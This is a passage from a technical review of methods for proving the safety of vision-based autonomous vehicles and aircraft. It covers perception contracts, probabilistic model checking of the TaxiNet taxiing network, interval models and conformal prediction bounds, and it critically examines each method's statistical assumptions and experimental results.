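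The landing program uses the ellipsoid to decide whether to act on a measurement. If the ellipsoid fits into a box of 10 by 10 by 5 centimetres, the quadcopter flies to the top of it and switches off its motors. Otherwise it moves to the near surface of the ellipsoid and measures again. It landed within the required box in all 10 runs. A version that acted on its first measurement succeeded in only 1 of 10, but Sun and colleagues did not compare the method with a program that simply flies closer and measures again. They also note that new measurements need not be more accurate, so the quadcopter might never land.

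A theorem bounds the probability of a miss, but for this network the bound is probably above 1 and therefore uninformative. One term in the bound grows with the square root of the ratio of network parameters to samples, and the network has about 10,000 parameters, twice the number of samples. The measured error rate is an average over all measurements, but the quadcopter lands only after a measurement with a small ellipsoid, and misses may be more common among those measurements.

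### Choosing the riskiest state

Miao and colleagues use a similar idea to correct a car's perception while it drives. Their first step is to find the preimage of the contract, the set of all states in which the contract allows the present percept z:

M⁻¹(z) = {x : z lies in M(x)}.

If the network conforms to M, this set contains the true state, but how much it narrows that state down depends on the contract. The loosest safe contract for the one-dimensional vehicle allows readings from 5y − 9.5 to 5y + 9.5 metres at offset y, so a reading of zero means only that the vehicle is within 1.9 metres of the centre line. A useful preimage requires a contract that matches the network's actual errors much more closely.

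Miao and colleagues learn the preimage directly from 5,000 pairs of states and percepts. They use a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Running it repeatedly on the same percept gives a range of possible states.

The second step happens while the car is driving. A risk function J assigns a number to each state, and the program picks the riskiest state that is in both the preimage and the invariant R. It then gives the controller the percept that a perfect network would produce in that state. For instance, if the car ahead could be 18 to 32 metres away, the controller receives 18.

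A theorem shows that this heuristic is safe under two conditions. The preimage must always contain the true state, and any command that keeps a state in R must also keep every less risky state in R. The chosen state is then at least as risky as the true one, so any command that is safe for the chosen state is also safe for the car.

The condition on risk is plausible for braking, since braking that is hard enough at 18 metres is also hard enough at 32. It can fail for steering if risk means distance from the centre line. A vehicle 2 metres to the left is then riskier than one 1.8 metres to the right. Moving 0.4 metres to the right is safe for the vehicle on the left, but takes the vehicle on the right past the 2-metre limit. In the experiments, J depends on the distance to the car ahead, the position in the lane and the heading. Miao and colleagues chose the weights of these terms by trial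 and give no proof that J satisfies the condition.

They tested the correction in the CARLA simulator, using one network to detect the car ahead and LaneNet to detect the lane. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering rules gave 54 scenarios, all of them safe with perfect perception. Without correction, the car was safe in the 9 clear-weather scenarios and unsafe in the 45 with fog and rain. The correction kept the 9 safe and made 33 of the 45 (73%) safe. The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the correction did not achieve safety by making the car crawl or stop.

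On new data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the theorem's other condition doesn't hold either. Miao and colleagues found times when the preimage missed the true state in the logs of all 12 failed scenarios, and they blame these misses for the failures. But with a miss rate of 8.8%, many successful runs probably had misses too. The steering rule also made a large difference. The correction made 15 of 15 unsafe scenarios safe with a simple geometric rule, 12 of 15 with a version of the Stanley controller, and 6 of 15 with a rule that aims at a point further along the lane.

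### Is a narrower claim still useful?

Mitra and colleagues describe refinement as a way to discover safe operating conditions. One could object that the algorithm makes the safety claim true by excluding the conditions that violate it. It can shrink the range almost to the nominal condition, which developers chose because the system works there. A proof for clear air and full light does not cover the fog in which the drone crashes.

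Engineers routinely limit a safety claim to stated conditions. The SAE standard for automated driving, which Lockheed Martin (2023) quotes in workshop slides, defines an operational design domain as the conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including restrictions on place, weather and time of day. Outside the ranges of conditions that the algorithm kept, 8 of 10 landings and 19 of 20 drone flights failed, which indicates that it doesn't remove conditions arbitrarily. Airport operators who know which sun angles cause the runway detector to fail can schedule landings around them.

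The range is useful only if the operator can tell whether the vehicle is inside it. The operator can calculate the sun's angle to the runway from the date, the time and a map. But an ambient intensity of 0.6 is a simulator setting, and *Refining Perception Contracts* gives no way to convert it into a light meter reading. The two numbers also don't account for a dirty lens, a wet runway or worn markings, so an aircraft could be within the stated range on both and still receive images unlike any in the data. Mitra's group acknowledges that its guarantees hold only if conditions in operation have the same distribution as in the samples.

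Miao and colleagues' Bayesian network estimates the conditions as well as the state, but the correction method discards the estimate of the conditions. They propose using the preimage to identify conditions that could lead to danger. It might also help a car recognise that it has left its operating range, although the three numbers in its percept (heading, lane offset and distance to the car ahead) probably contain little information about fog. A vehicle also has to recognise the problem early enough to act. An aircraft can check the light before it descends and abort the approach if the light changes, but a car that enters a fog bank at speed may have no safe option left.

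## Error frequencies from taxiway images in a probabilistic model

In the landing, drone and driving experiments, some of the network's estimates fell outside the contract, and the safety theorems didn't cover those runs. Another approach allows the network to make any error, counts how often it makes each one, and computes the probability that the errors lead to an accident. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to TaxiNet, the taxiing network whose weakest assumption appears above. It computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, but doesn't prove that the aircraft stays on it.

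### A table in place of the camera

The method replaces the camera and the network in the closed loop with a random draw, which returns each possible estimate with a fixed probability for each true state. This requires a finite number of states, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the distance from the centre line into five ranges (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and the heading into three (straight, left and right). TaxiNet computes two continuous numbers from a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, but the model uses only the ranges they fall in.

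The probabilities come from 11,108 labelled images that an industry partner supplied. Păsăreanu and colleagues run the network on each image and count how often it reports each range for each true one. Developers call such a table a confusion matrix and routinely use it to evaluate classifiers. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Total |
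|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

When the aircraft points straight ahead in the model, the draw returns "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. These are the entries in the first row divided by 7,035. A second table does the same for distance.

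TaxiNet assigns 69.99% of the images to the correct heading range and 62.39% to the correct distance range. Its average errors are 7.86 degrees and 1.185 metres. It correctly classifies 95.7% of the left-pointing images but only 51.6% of the right-pointing ones, which Păsăreanu and colleagues think may be due to the position of the camera. It also correctly classifies 84.2% of the centre-line images, but only 25.4% of the far-left and 35.6% of the far-right ones, probably because its training images mainly showed aircraft following the line. The network is therefore least accurate near the edges of the taxiway, where errors are most dangerous.

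The tables in Păsăreanu and colleagues' paper contain a few "blatant" errors, such as confusing the left side of the taxiway with the right, although the paper says the network makes none and points to the zeros in the tables. The network classifies four of 2,693 images from the left range as right, and four of 3,304 from the right range as left. It also classifies 211 of the 1,972 right-pointing images, more than a tenth, as left-pointing.

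### The probability of leaving the taxiway

The controller steers towards the centre line, and goes straight if the reported heading already leads there. The aircraft moves as in the earlier taxiing model, where a turn from a straight heading takes it one range to the side and leaves it pointing that way. If it then goes straight, it moves another range in the same direction. These rules and the random draw make the model a discrete-time Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one.

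Consider an aircraft that is on the centre line and points straight. The controller should go straight. It does so if both reports are correct, and also if two errors cancel out, for example if the network places the aircraft to the right of the line but pointing left. The probability of the correct command is

0.842 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.021 + 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.614.

The controller turns right with probability 0.266 and left with probability 0.121. After a right turn, it mistakenly goes straight with probability 0.199, which takes the aircraft to the far-right range. It then mistakenly goes straight again with probability 0.172, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway. This route has a probability of 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.9%. The same route on the left has a probability of 0.006%, because the network is much better at recognising an aircraft that points left.

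PRISM, the model checker that also tested the taxiing monitor, adds up the probabilities of all such routes. It takes less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps, which allows 29 movements. Păsăreanu and colleagues present the results as curves, and the values below come from their published model code. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight, and each run ends at the first failure. The guard is a check that rejects some images.

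| Movements | Leaves taxiway, no guard | Leaves taxiway, with guard | Exceeds heading limit, no guard | Exceeds heading limit, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 7.1% | 4.1% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| 29 | 21% | 14% | 25% | 13% |

Without the guard, almost half of the runs fail within 29 movements. This doesn't predict how often a real aircraft would fail, because a single wrong command in the model moves the aircraft sideways by a whole range, whereas a real aircraft would take several more images while it drifted that far. The model also leaves out speed, so a step doesn't represent any particular length of time. The probabilities are more useful for comparing two networks in the same model, or for finding the errors that contribute most to the risk, which here are the errors on right-pointing images.

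### A guard that rejects images

The guard consists of rules about the values of neurons inside the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet on a separate set of 5,554 images and trained a decision tree to recognise the neuron values that accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One resulting rule sets limits on the values of seven neurons. It matched 755 images, and the network was wrong by more than the permitted amount on all of them. In operation, the system discards an image that matches a rule and takes another. If ten images in a row match, it aborts.

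Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the guard. Among these, accuracy rose to 65.78% for distance and 76% for heading, and average errors fell to 1.07 metres and 6.39 degrees. The guard helped most with right-pointing aircraft. The network reported 63.2% of them correctly, up from 51.6%, and 4.8% as left-pointing, down from 10.7%. But in the range just right of the centre line, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 62.8%.

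The guard reduces the probability of leaving the taxiway by more than half over three movements and by about a third over 29. Păsăreanu and colleagues take this as a sign that better accuracy leads to better safety. That's true in this model, but a higher average accuracy alone doesn't establish that a network is safer, because a network that improved only on the centre line could have the same average and still misread the states from which the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

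The calculated probability of aborting is about one in a million, which Păsăreanu and colleagues count as evidence that the fail-safe works well. The model assumes that each new image fails the check with probability 0.179, independently of the one before, so the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million for each step. But two photographs taken from the same place in the same light look almost the same and will probably match the same rule. If all ten images always passed or failed together, the system would abort with probability 0.179 at every step, and only 14% of runs would complete ten steps.

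The model also uses one pass rate for all states, although the rate varies from 79% for aircraft pointing straight to 95% for those pointing left. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention separate rates as a refinement, and their counts are enough to compute them.

### Confidence intervals and empty cells

The frequencies are estimates and would be different for another 11,108 images. To allow for this, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a tool that computes confidence intervals for the results of model checking. FACT replaces each estimated probability with an unknown, derives a formula for the failure probability in terms of the unknowns, and finds the formula's smallest and largest values compatible with the counts. The reported intervals, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, are narrower with the guard than without it.

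The formula grows quickly with the length of the run, and FACT could not go beyond a horizon of 4 steps within a two-hour limit. Four steps allow three movements, the minimum an aircraft starting on the centre line needs to leave the taxiway. The confidence intervals therefore cover only the shortest possible ways off the taxiway, and there are none for the failure probabilities of longer runs.

Păsăreanu and colleagues had to leave out every error that does not occur in the data. None of the 2,101 left-pointing images in the table was classified as right-pointing, so the model assigns this error a probability of zero. If the true rate were p, the probability of seeing no such error in 2,101 independent images would be (1 − p)²¹⁰¹. This falls to 5% at p = 0.0014, so with 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.0014. At that rate, the probability of at least one such error over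 30 independent visits to left-pointing states would be 1 − (1 − 0.0014)³⁰, or about 4%.

One such error is often enough to cause a failure. If the aircraft is on the centre line pointing left and the network reports that it points right, the controller turns further left in 99% of cases and the aircraft exceeds its heading limit.

Păsăreanu and colleagues computed one interval with and without these errors and found very little difference, although including them raised the computing time from 6 to 141 seconds. But this comparison covered the heading limit over only two movements, which gives the aircraft one opportunity to misread a left-pointing state. Omitting the errors also matters little for TaxiNet over longer runs. In the model without the guard, the aircraft points left in about 18% of steps, so an error rate of 0.0014 adds at most 0.025 percentage points to a failure rate of about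 2.3% per step.

If the network were much better, the empty cells in the table would matter more than the others. Most of the dangerous errors would not appear in a table of ten thousand images. If none appeared, PRISM would compute a failure probability of zero, even though the true probability could be several per cent over a long run. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using formal analysis of the network to prove that certain errors never occur, but nobody can specify the set of images that such a proof would have to cover.

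### Errors that occur together

The two tables treat the distance and heading estimates as independent, even though both come from the same image. A line that appears shifted to one side in a photograph can suggest either a sideways offset or an angle, so an image that misleads the network about one may well mislead it about the other. For an aircraft that points straight along the centre line, assuming independence gives a 61% probability of the correct command, but the same tables are consistent with any value from 52% to 83%, depending on how the errors coincide. Păsăreanu and colleagues chose separate tables to keep the model simple and note that a joint table would be more precise. A joint table would have 15 rows and 15 columns, with fewer images per cell and therefore more empty cells.

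The model also draws each step's error independently, whereas a shadow or a wet patch can affect many images in a row. For example, an aircraft on the centre line exceeds its heading limit if the controller wrongly turns right twice. The two mistakes have probabilities of 0.266 and 0.037, so the model gives a 1% probability of both. If the same lighting caused both, that probability could be as high as 3.7%, the frequency of the rarer mistake. Persistent conditions can also make failures less frequent over many runs, because they concentrate the errors in a few bad runs. The tables don't contain enough information to show which effect is stronger.

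Păsăreanu and colleagues also state two further assumptions, that conditions stay the same over time and that the images are independent samples from those conditions. The second assumption has to hold for each row of the table. The row for the far-left range comes from 398 images. In operation, an aircraft that starts on the centre line gets that far left only after several misreadings, so probably in conditions that are hard for the network. Unless the 398 images come from equally hard conditions, the error frequency in that row is too low. Păsăreanu and colleagues call relaxing these assumptions challenging but important, and they plan to use images from a wider variety of conditions. Pooling those images in one table would give average error frequencies, which could be too low for fog and too high for clear weather.

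The estimates of how often the taxiing monitor would intervene use frequencies from the same images, so they depend on the same assumptions.

### Intervals that cover a whole range of states

A table also gives one frequency for a whole range of positions, although the network's accuracy can change within the range. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that the taxiing analysis does not account for this variation. Their own perception model is meant to be conservative, meaning that the safety probability it yields should not exceed the true one. They test it on a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle, so perception has only two possible outputs, "detected" and "not detected".

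The method divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and counts the detections in each bin. For each bin, it then computes a Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains the true detection rate with a probability at least as high as its stated confidence level. All the intervals have to be correct at once, so each needs a higher confidence level than the final result. With 20 bins and 95% confidence overall, each interval needs 99.75% confidence, so that the chances of error add up to at most 5%.

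The interval covers only the average rate in the bin. In one of the experiments, the detection probability at a distance of x metres is 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))), which is 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. The average for a bin from 30 to 40 metres is close to 50%. With enough data, the interval might run from 48% to 52%, well above the true rate for a car 40 metres away. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data by logistic regression, measure how much the curve changes within the bin, and extend the interval by that amount at both ends. Here the change is 24.5 percentage points, so the interval becomes 23.5% to 76.5%.

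Narrower bins need less of this widening, but each contains fewer images, so the confidence intervals themselves become wider. More bins also make the model slower to check.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The model checker searches these ranges for the values that make a collision most likely. A theorem states that, with the chosen confidence, the true safety probability lies between the lowest and highest results. The theorem assumes that the model of the car and controller is sound and that the detection rate changes within each bin by no more than the fitted curve does.

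Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator with the YOLO11 object detector. They collected 181,000 images from 500 approaches to a parked car at 6 metres per second. They then ran 500 braking tests, each starting at a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, so the true crash probability is between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. For every bin width they tried, the interval from their method contained the corresponding range of safety probabilities. The result from a model with plain frequencies, like the main taxiing model, never contained the true value. Confidence intervals without the extra widening worked only for narrow bins.

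This is good evidence that plain frequencies can be misleading, but the guarantee is weaker than the theorem suggests. A Clopper-Pearson interval assumes that each image is an independent trial, but each approach produced about 360 images of the same red car, roughly half a metre apart, so the intervals may be too narrow. The widening also depends on the logistic curve, and a version of the method that took its detection rates directly from this curve gave wrong results for narrow bins in CARLA. Cleaveland and colleagues say that the assumption about the curve largely held in their tests, and they leave studying it theoretically to future work.

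Empty cells remain a problem for interval models. The algorithms that check these models require every possible transition to have a probability above zero, because the set of possible transitions must not change as the probabilities vary. But the confidence interval for an error that never occurred in the data starts at zero. Developers must either declare the error impossible, as in the taxiing study, or assign it a small positive minimum.

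### Checking the table in a new environment

Most of these models do not cover conditions that differ from those in the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* adds a check on data from a new environment. The combined guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. A model checker computes β from an interval model built in the original environment. To find γ, developers collect labelled estimates in the new environment and compare them with the model's intervals.

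The comparison is Bayesian. For each tile, a small region of states, it starts by treating all possible sets of error frequencies as equally likely and updates this distribution with the new counts. It then draws many random sets of frequencies from the updated distribution. The share of these sets that lie inside the intervals is the confidence that the old model still applies in that tile.

One test uses a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint whose position it knows only roughly. The state space has 576 tiles, with 200 estimates for each. In four new datasets from the original environment, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. When the estimates were shifted by 2.45 units or more, the confidence fell to zero, and the agent reached the waypoint in about half of the runs or fewer. The check therefore detects large shifts, but the evaluation left out smaller ones because it wasn't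 clear whether the original model still applied to them.

These confidence values are medians over the tiles, so up to half of the tiles may have a lower value. The paper uses the median because tiles with little new data would otherwise dominate the result. The median can indicate that conditions have changed, but it is not the γ in the theorem, because the theorem requires the new environment to match the intervals in every tile. If each of the 576 tiles had an independent confidence of 0.75, the confidence that all of them match would be practically zero.

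The original intervals have a similar weakness. The published algorithm adjusts their confidence level for the number of possible estimates in a tile but not for the number of tiles. At a nominal confidence of 95%, an average of up to 29 of the 576 tiles could have an interval that misses the true frequency. The algorithm also computes intervals only for estimates that occur in the data, so, like the taxiing analysis, it leaves out unobserved errors.

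The proven probabilities depend heavily on tile size. In one comparison, the proven probability of reaching the waypoint was 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide and 99.98% with tiles half as wide. A low value may therefore reflect a coarse grid more than any danger.

In the other test, a network uses camera images to estimate the position of a simulated car that has to build up momentum in a valley to climb a hill. The model has 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions, although the car has only two state variables, position and speed. The paper gives a guaranteed success probability of 99.91% for two states. In both, the car is already climbing the hill, close to the goal and at or near its top speed.

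The validation step also needs images with measured ground truth from the new environment. With enough of these images, developers could build a new table for those conditions, so the check is most useful when they have too few to build one but enough to show that the old table no longer fits. The check takes place before the vehicle enters service, so it can't detect a change in the weather during a run.

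## High-confidence error bounds for whole runs

The taxiing model assumes that the errors on images from the same run are independent. Conformal prediction doesn't need that assumption. It uses the errors from past runs to compute a bound that the errors in a new run will stay within with a chosen probability. A reachability program then assumes the bound holds, and the resulting proof holds with at least that probability.

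### A bound from ranks

Suppose that developers have measured one error in each of N past runs, called calibration runs, and want a bound on the error in the next run. They have to assume that the N + 1 errors are exchangeable, which means that they are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The new error is then as likely to be the smallest of the N + 1 as the second smallest or the largest, and the probability that it is among the p smallest is p/(N + 1). For a failure allowance α, this probability has to be at least 1 − α, and the smallest p that achieves this is

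p = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The bound is the p-th smallest of the N measured errors.

With 199 runs and an allowance of 5%, p is 200 × 0.95 = 190. The new error exceeds the 190th smallest measured error only if it is one of the ten largest of all 200, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. This calculation doesn't require knowing how the network works or how its errors are distributed. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) add in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that, under mild assumptions, the bound holds with a probability of at most 1 − α + 1/(N + 1), so it is only slightly looser than necessary. These probabilities are averages over all the calibration sets developers might have drawn, so the bound from a particular set can hold somewhat less often.

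If there are too few runs, p equals N + 1, and no measured error has that rank. The bound is then infinite. It is finite only if

N ≥ 1/α − 1,

so an allowance of 5% needs at least 19 runs.

### One number per run

Developers cannot meet this minimum by counting every image as a sample. Suppose they take 199 images from one drive on a clear day, and the next drive is in fog. The errors in the fog may all be larger than the errors on those 199 images, so a new error is not equally likely to have any rank. Neighbouring images also add little new information. Whole runs are exchangeable if their starting positions and conditions are all drawn in the same way.

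The proof also needs an error bound that holds throughout the run, because a bound that holds for 95% of images would fail about five times in 100 steps.

One solution is to compute a separate bound for each step. The errors at step 40 of the calibration runs are exchangeable with the error at step 40 of the new run, so the rank argument applies. The probability that at least one of the 100 bounds fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. Splitting an overall allowance of 5% equally leaves 0.05% for each step, so a finite bound needs at least 1,999 calibration runs. With exactly 1,999, the bound at each step is the largest calibration error at that step. The sum also overstates the risk, because a run that exceeds the bound at 30 steps is counted 30 times.

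The other solution is to reduce each run to one score, its largest error. With 199 runs, the bound is the 190th smallest of the 199 largest errors. A new run's error stays within this bound at all 100 steps with probability at least 95%, however the errors within the run depend on each other. Nineteen runs are enough to give a finite bound at this confidence level.

A single bound for the whole run must cover the worst moment. If a network is accurate to 5 centimetres on straights and 40 centimetres in bends, the bound is about 40 centimetres everywhere. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) lets the bound vary with time. Each step has a weight, and the score of a run is its largest weighted error. If C is the conformal bound on this score and wₜ is the weight of step t, the error at step t is at most C/wₜ. The method computes the weights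 by optimisation on one set of runs and the scores on a second set, because the rank argument fails if the same errors determine both.

Such a bound is tight only if all runs are in a difficult place at the same time. If one car reaches the bend at step 40 and another at step 55, the bound has to be large from step 40 onwards, even for the car that is still on the straight.

### Bounds that depend on the state

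In their paper on state-dependent conformal prediction, Geng and colleagues instead divide the vehicle's states into regions. Each region i has a failure allowance αᵢ, and the allowances add up to α. A run's score in a region is its largest error across all its visits to that region. The rank formula turns these scores into a bound bᵢ for the region. The braking model of Cleaveland and colleagues also divides the states, but it treats every image as a separate trial, whereas Geng and colleagues use one score per region from each run.

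By the union bound, the probability that a run breaks the error bound in at least one region is at most α₁ + α₂ + … = α. Let H(x) be the error bound for the region that contains state x. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the error stays within H(x) at every step of the run.

Each region needs enough runs that visit it, and N counts only those runs. For an allowance of 1%, N must be at least 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. With 98 visits, p is ⌈99 × 0.99⌉ = 99, one more than the number of scores, so the bound is infinite. If five regions share a 5% allowance equally, each needs at least 99 visiting runs. With nine regions, each needs at least 179.

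Using more regions separates accurate perception from inaccurate perception more sharply, but it also gives each region a smaller allowance, which pushes its bound towards the largest error in the data. With seven equal regions and 1,500 runs that visit all of them, each bound is the tenth largest score. With a single region, the bound would be about the 75th largest.

Geng and colleagues choose the boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the better half of a set of candidate divisions, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats this for 100 generations. It favors divisions with small bounds in the regions that the vehicle visits most, and gives early steps more weight because early uncertainty grows during the analysis. The algorithm can also distribute the allowances unequally. A larger allowance lets the bound ignore more runs, which is useful in a region where a few runs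 have very large errors. Where all scores are similar, reducing the allowance increases the bound only slightly.

### From the bound to reachable sets

The theorem that carries the bound into a safety proof needs little more than this. A program computes reachable sets X₁, X₂, …, X_T on the assumption that each error stays within H. Suppose that in a real run the state xₜ lies outside Xₜ at some step. Then an earlier error must have exceeded H, because otherwise the program would have included xₜ. This happens with a probability of at most α, so

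P(xₜ lies in Xₜ for every t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − α.

If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the run is safe with at least that probability.

H is a perception contract whose permitted error depends on the region, but the probability of conformance now applies to a whole run. A typical simulated landing had about 14 estimates outside its contract, whereas at least 95% of runs have none outside H. The theorem also covers perception with memory, such as a particle filter, because it assumes nothing about how the errors within a run are related.

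The motion model still has to be sound. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) addresses this by using conformal bounds on a learned motion model's errors in its reachability analysis. It doesn't cover errors in perception.

### Mountain Car

Geng and colleagues first tested the method on Mountain Car, the simulated hill-climbing task from the previous section. A convolutional network estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel greyscale image, and a small neural network chooses the thrust. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the work, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, that the controller receives the true speed because a single image doesn't show it.

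The paper uses 4,000 simulated runs of 90 steps each, with 500 for choosing the regions, 1,500 for computing the bounds and 2,000 for testing them. The confidence level was 95%. The paper shows the error bounds only as curves, but the widths of the reachable sets indicate how tight the bounds are. The track spans positions from −1.2 to 0.6, a length of 1.8 units.

| Bound | Sum of widths over 90 steps | Largest width | Computing time | Test runs within the bound |
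|---|---|---|---|---|
| By state, 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116 h | 95.1% |
| By state, 3 regions | 6.072 | 0.203 | 100 h | 95.3% |
| By state, 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107 h | 95.4% |
| By state, 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256 h | 95.2% |
| By time, weights from 50 runs | 5.698 | 0.210 | 49 h | 94.8% |
| By time, weights from 200 runs | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48 h | 94.2% |

The state-based rows use equal allowances. With seven regions, the sum of widths is 21% smaller than with the best time-based bound, but the analysis takes five times as long. When a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, the program has to follow each part separately. Unequal allowances made little difference here, giving a sum of 4.362 with seven regions.

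Waite and colleagues also tried one bound for all states, which produced a reachable set 0.939 wide, more than half of the track. Cutting the track into equal parts did not help reliably. The largest width was 0.230 with four parts but 0.520 with five. Most of the benefit therefore depends on where the boundaries lie.

The test figures agree well with the theory. The 94.2% for one time-based bound is below the target, but with 2,000 test runs and a calibration set of similar size, chance could easily explain the difference.

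Geng and colleagues trained the network on images with altered contrast and then used blurred ones, which they present as a test under distribution shift. The calibration runs contained the same blur as the test runs, so the result shows that conformal prediction can give valid bounds for a network used outside its training conditions if developers have calibration data from the new conditions. It doesn't show that the bounds remain valid if conditions change after calibration.

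The two halves of the proof also use different starting positions. The calibration runs start anywhere from −0.55 to −0.45, but the reachable sets in the comparison start from −0.51 to −0.49, the middle fifth of that range. The 95% applies to the full range, so if all the failures came from the middle fifth, a quarter of the runs that start there could fail. Calibration runs from the middle fifth alone would remove the problem. Geng and colleagues also compare only the sizes of the reachable sets and don't state whether the sets prove that the car gets to the top of the hill.

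### A racing car in a corridor

The second experiment has an explicit safety result. It uses a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that must turn a corner between two corridors. The car has a laser scanner instead of a camera, and the scanner measures 21 distances. A convolutional network and a particle filter estimate how far the car is from a reference path and how much its heading differs from the path's. The controller adds the two estimates and steers 15 degrees to one side or the other, depending on the sign of the sum.

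There were again 4,000 runs, each with 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. Geng and colleagues used 1,000 runs to choose rectangular regions of the floor, 1,000 to compute the bounds and 2,000 for testing. Most large errors occurred near the corner.

With nine regions and unequal allowances, the reachable sets cover 2.456 square metres in total and stay at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls. With time-based bounds, the smallest total area was 2.469 square metres and the greatest minimum distance from the walls was 19.99 centimetres. Computation took 212 hours for the nine regions and 195 to 253 hours for the time-based bounds. Either kind of bound is enough to prove that the car avoids the walls for five seconds with a probability of at least 95%, if the motion model is right. If the distance is measured from the car's centre, the car's width takes up part of the margin.

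The state-based method gains far less here than on Mountain Car. Its area is only 0.5% smaller, even with the best of the several divisions that Geng and colleagues tried. But 97.5% of the test runs stayed within the state-based bounds, compared with 94.6% for the time-based bound with the smallest area. Geng and colleagues attribute the excess coverage to the union bound. Part of it may also come from regions that only some runs visit. If a tenth of the runs enter a region, allowing 1% of those runs to fail there adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but the union bound counts the full 1%.

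The controller accounts for most of the computing time because, whenever the range of possible estimates includes zero, the car may steer either way and the program has to follow both branches. The number of branches could double at every step. Geng and colleagues therefore group branches whose sets have nearby midpoints and enclose each group in one larger set. The proof remains valid because the larger set contains all the others, but the result is less precise. With at most 25 branches, the analysis takes 49 hours and proves that the car stays at least 9 centimetres from the wall. With 100, it takes 109 hours and proves a distance of 20.95 centimetres. Allowing 500 triples the time without increasing the distance. The car is closest to the wall just after the corner, before the number of branches becomes a problem.

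### Regions without data

Four cuts along one direction and three along the other divide the floor into 20 rectangles, but only nine contain data. The other eleven also need bounds, because the reachable sets include states that no real run visits and can extend into these empty rectangles. Geng and colleagues merge each empty rectangle with a neighbouring region that has data. If there are several such regions, they choose the one with the lowest bound.

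Borrowing these bounds has little effect on the 95% figure. The rank argument also applies to visits, so the probability that a new run is the only one of 1,001 to enter a given rectangle is at most 1 in 1,001. Even if the borrowed bounds were wrong in all eleven rectangles, they would add only about one percentage point to the failure rate.

The borrowed bound is more misleading to anyone who reads H as a description of the network. An empty rectangle provides no evidence about how accurate perception is there, and the lowest neighbouring bound is the least cautious guess. The vehicle may have avoided the area only because the controller kept it away. If a new controller, a push or a different starting position takes it there, the proof relies on an error bound nobody has measured in that area.

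### The same controller for calibration and operation

The calibration runs must use the same controller as the proof. A different controller takes the vehicle to different places, which changes the images and the errors, so the calibration runs and the new runs are no longer exchangeable.

Regions reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the score is the largest error during a visit and so depends on how long the visit lasts. Suppose that each image in a region has an independent 1% chance of a large error. A controller that crosses the region in two steps meets such an error in 2% of runs, while one that takes 20 steps meets one in 18%, although the network is no worse on any single image. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) notes that errors in predicting other agents' movements can also differ from the calibration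 data even within a region, because a new controller changes which states the vehicle visits there.

The requirement is hard to meet when the bound is used to improve the controller. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a controller that collects data without safety margins, computes a conformal bound and then adds a margin of that size. Other road users react to its more cautious driving, so the data no longer represent the conditions it will meet. The paper looks for a margin at which this process stabilizes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses the same problem by updating the controller in steps and using bounds that tolerate some change in the data.

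Another remedy is to enlarge the old bound. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset that covers the difference between scores under the current and next controllers. Developers can also give more weight to calibration data that resemble the new situation, but they must know how much more likely each observation has become. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such quantities are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces. For camera images, developers would need a probability for every possible image, which again requires the unknown function from the world to the image.

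Waite and colleagues leave two problems to future work, using data from a different controller and moving from a simulator to a real vehicle. Until someone solves the first problem, developers who retune the steering have to collect new runs and repeat the reachability analysis.

### Sets of possible states for taxiing

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) face the same obstacle in a different kind of proof. They use conformal prediction while the vehicle is operating. For each image, the network returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, much as an inverse contract does. A shield then filters the controller's commands, allowing only those that are acceptable in every state in the set.

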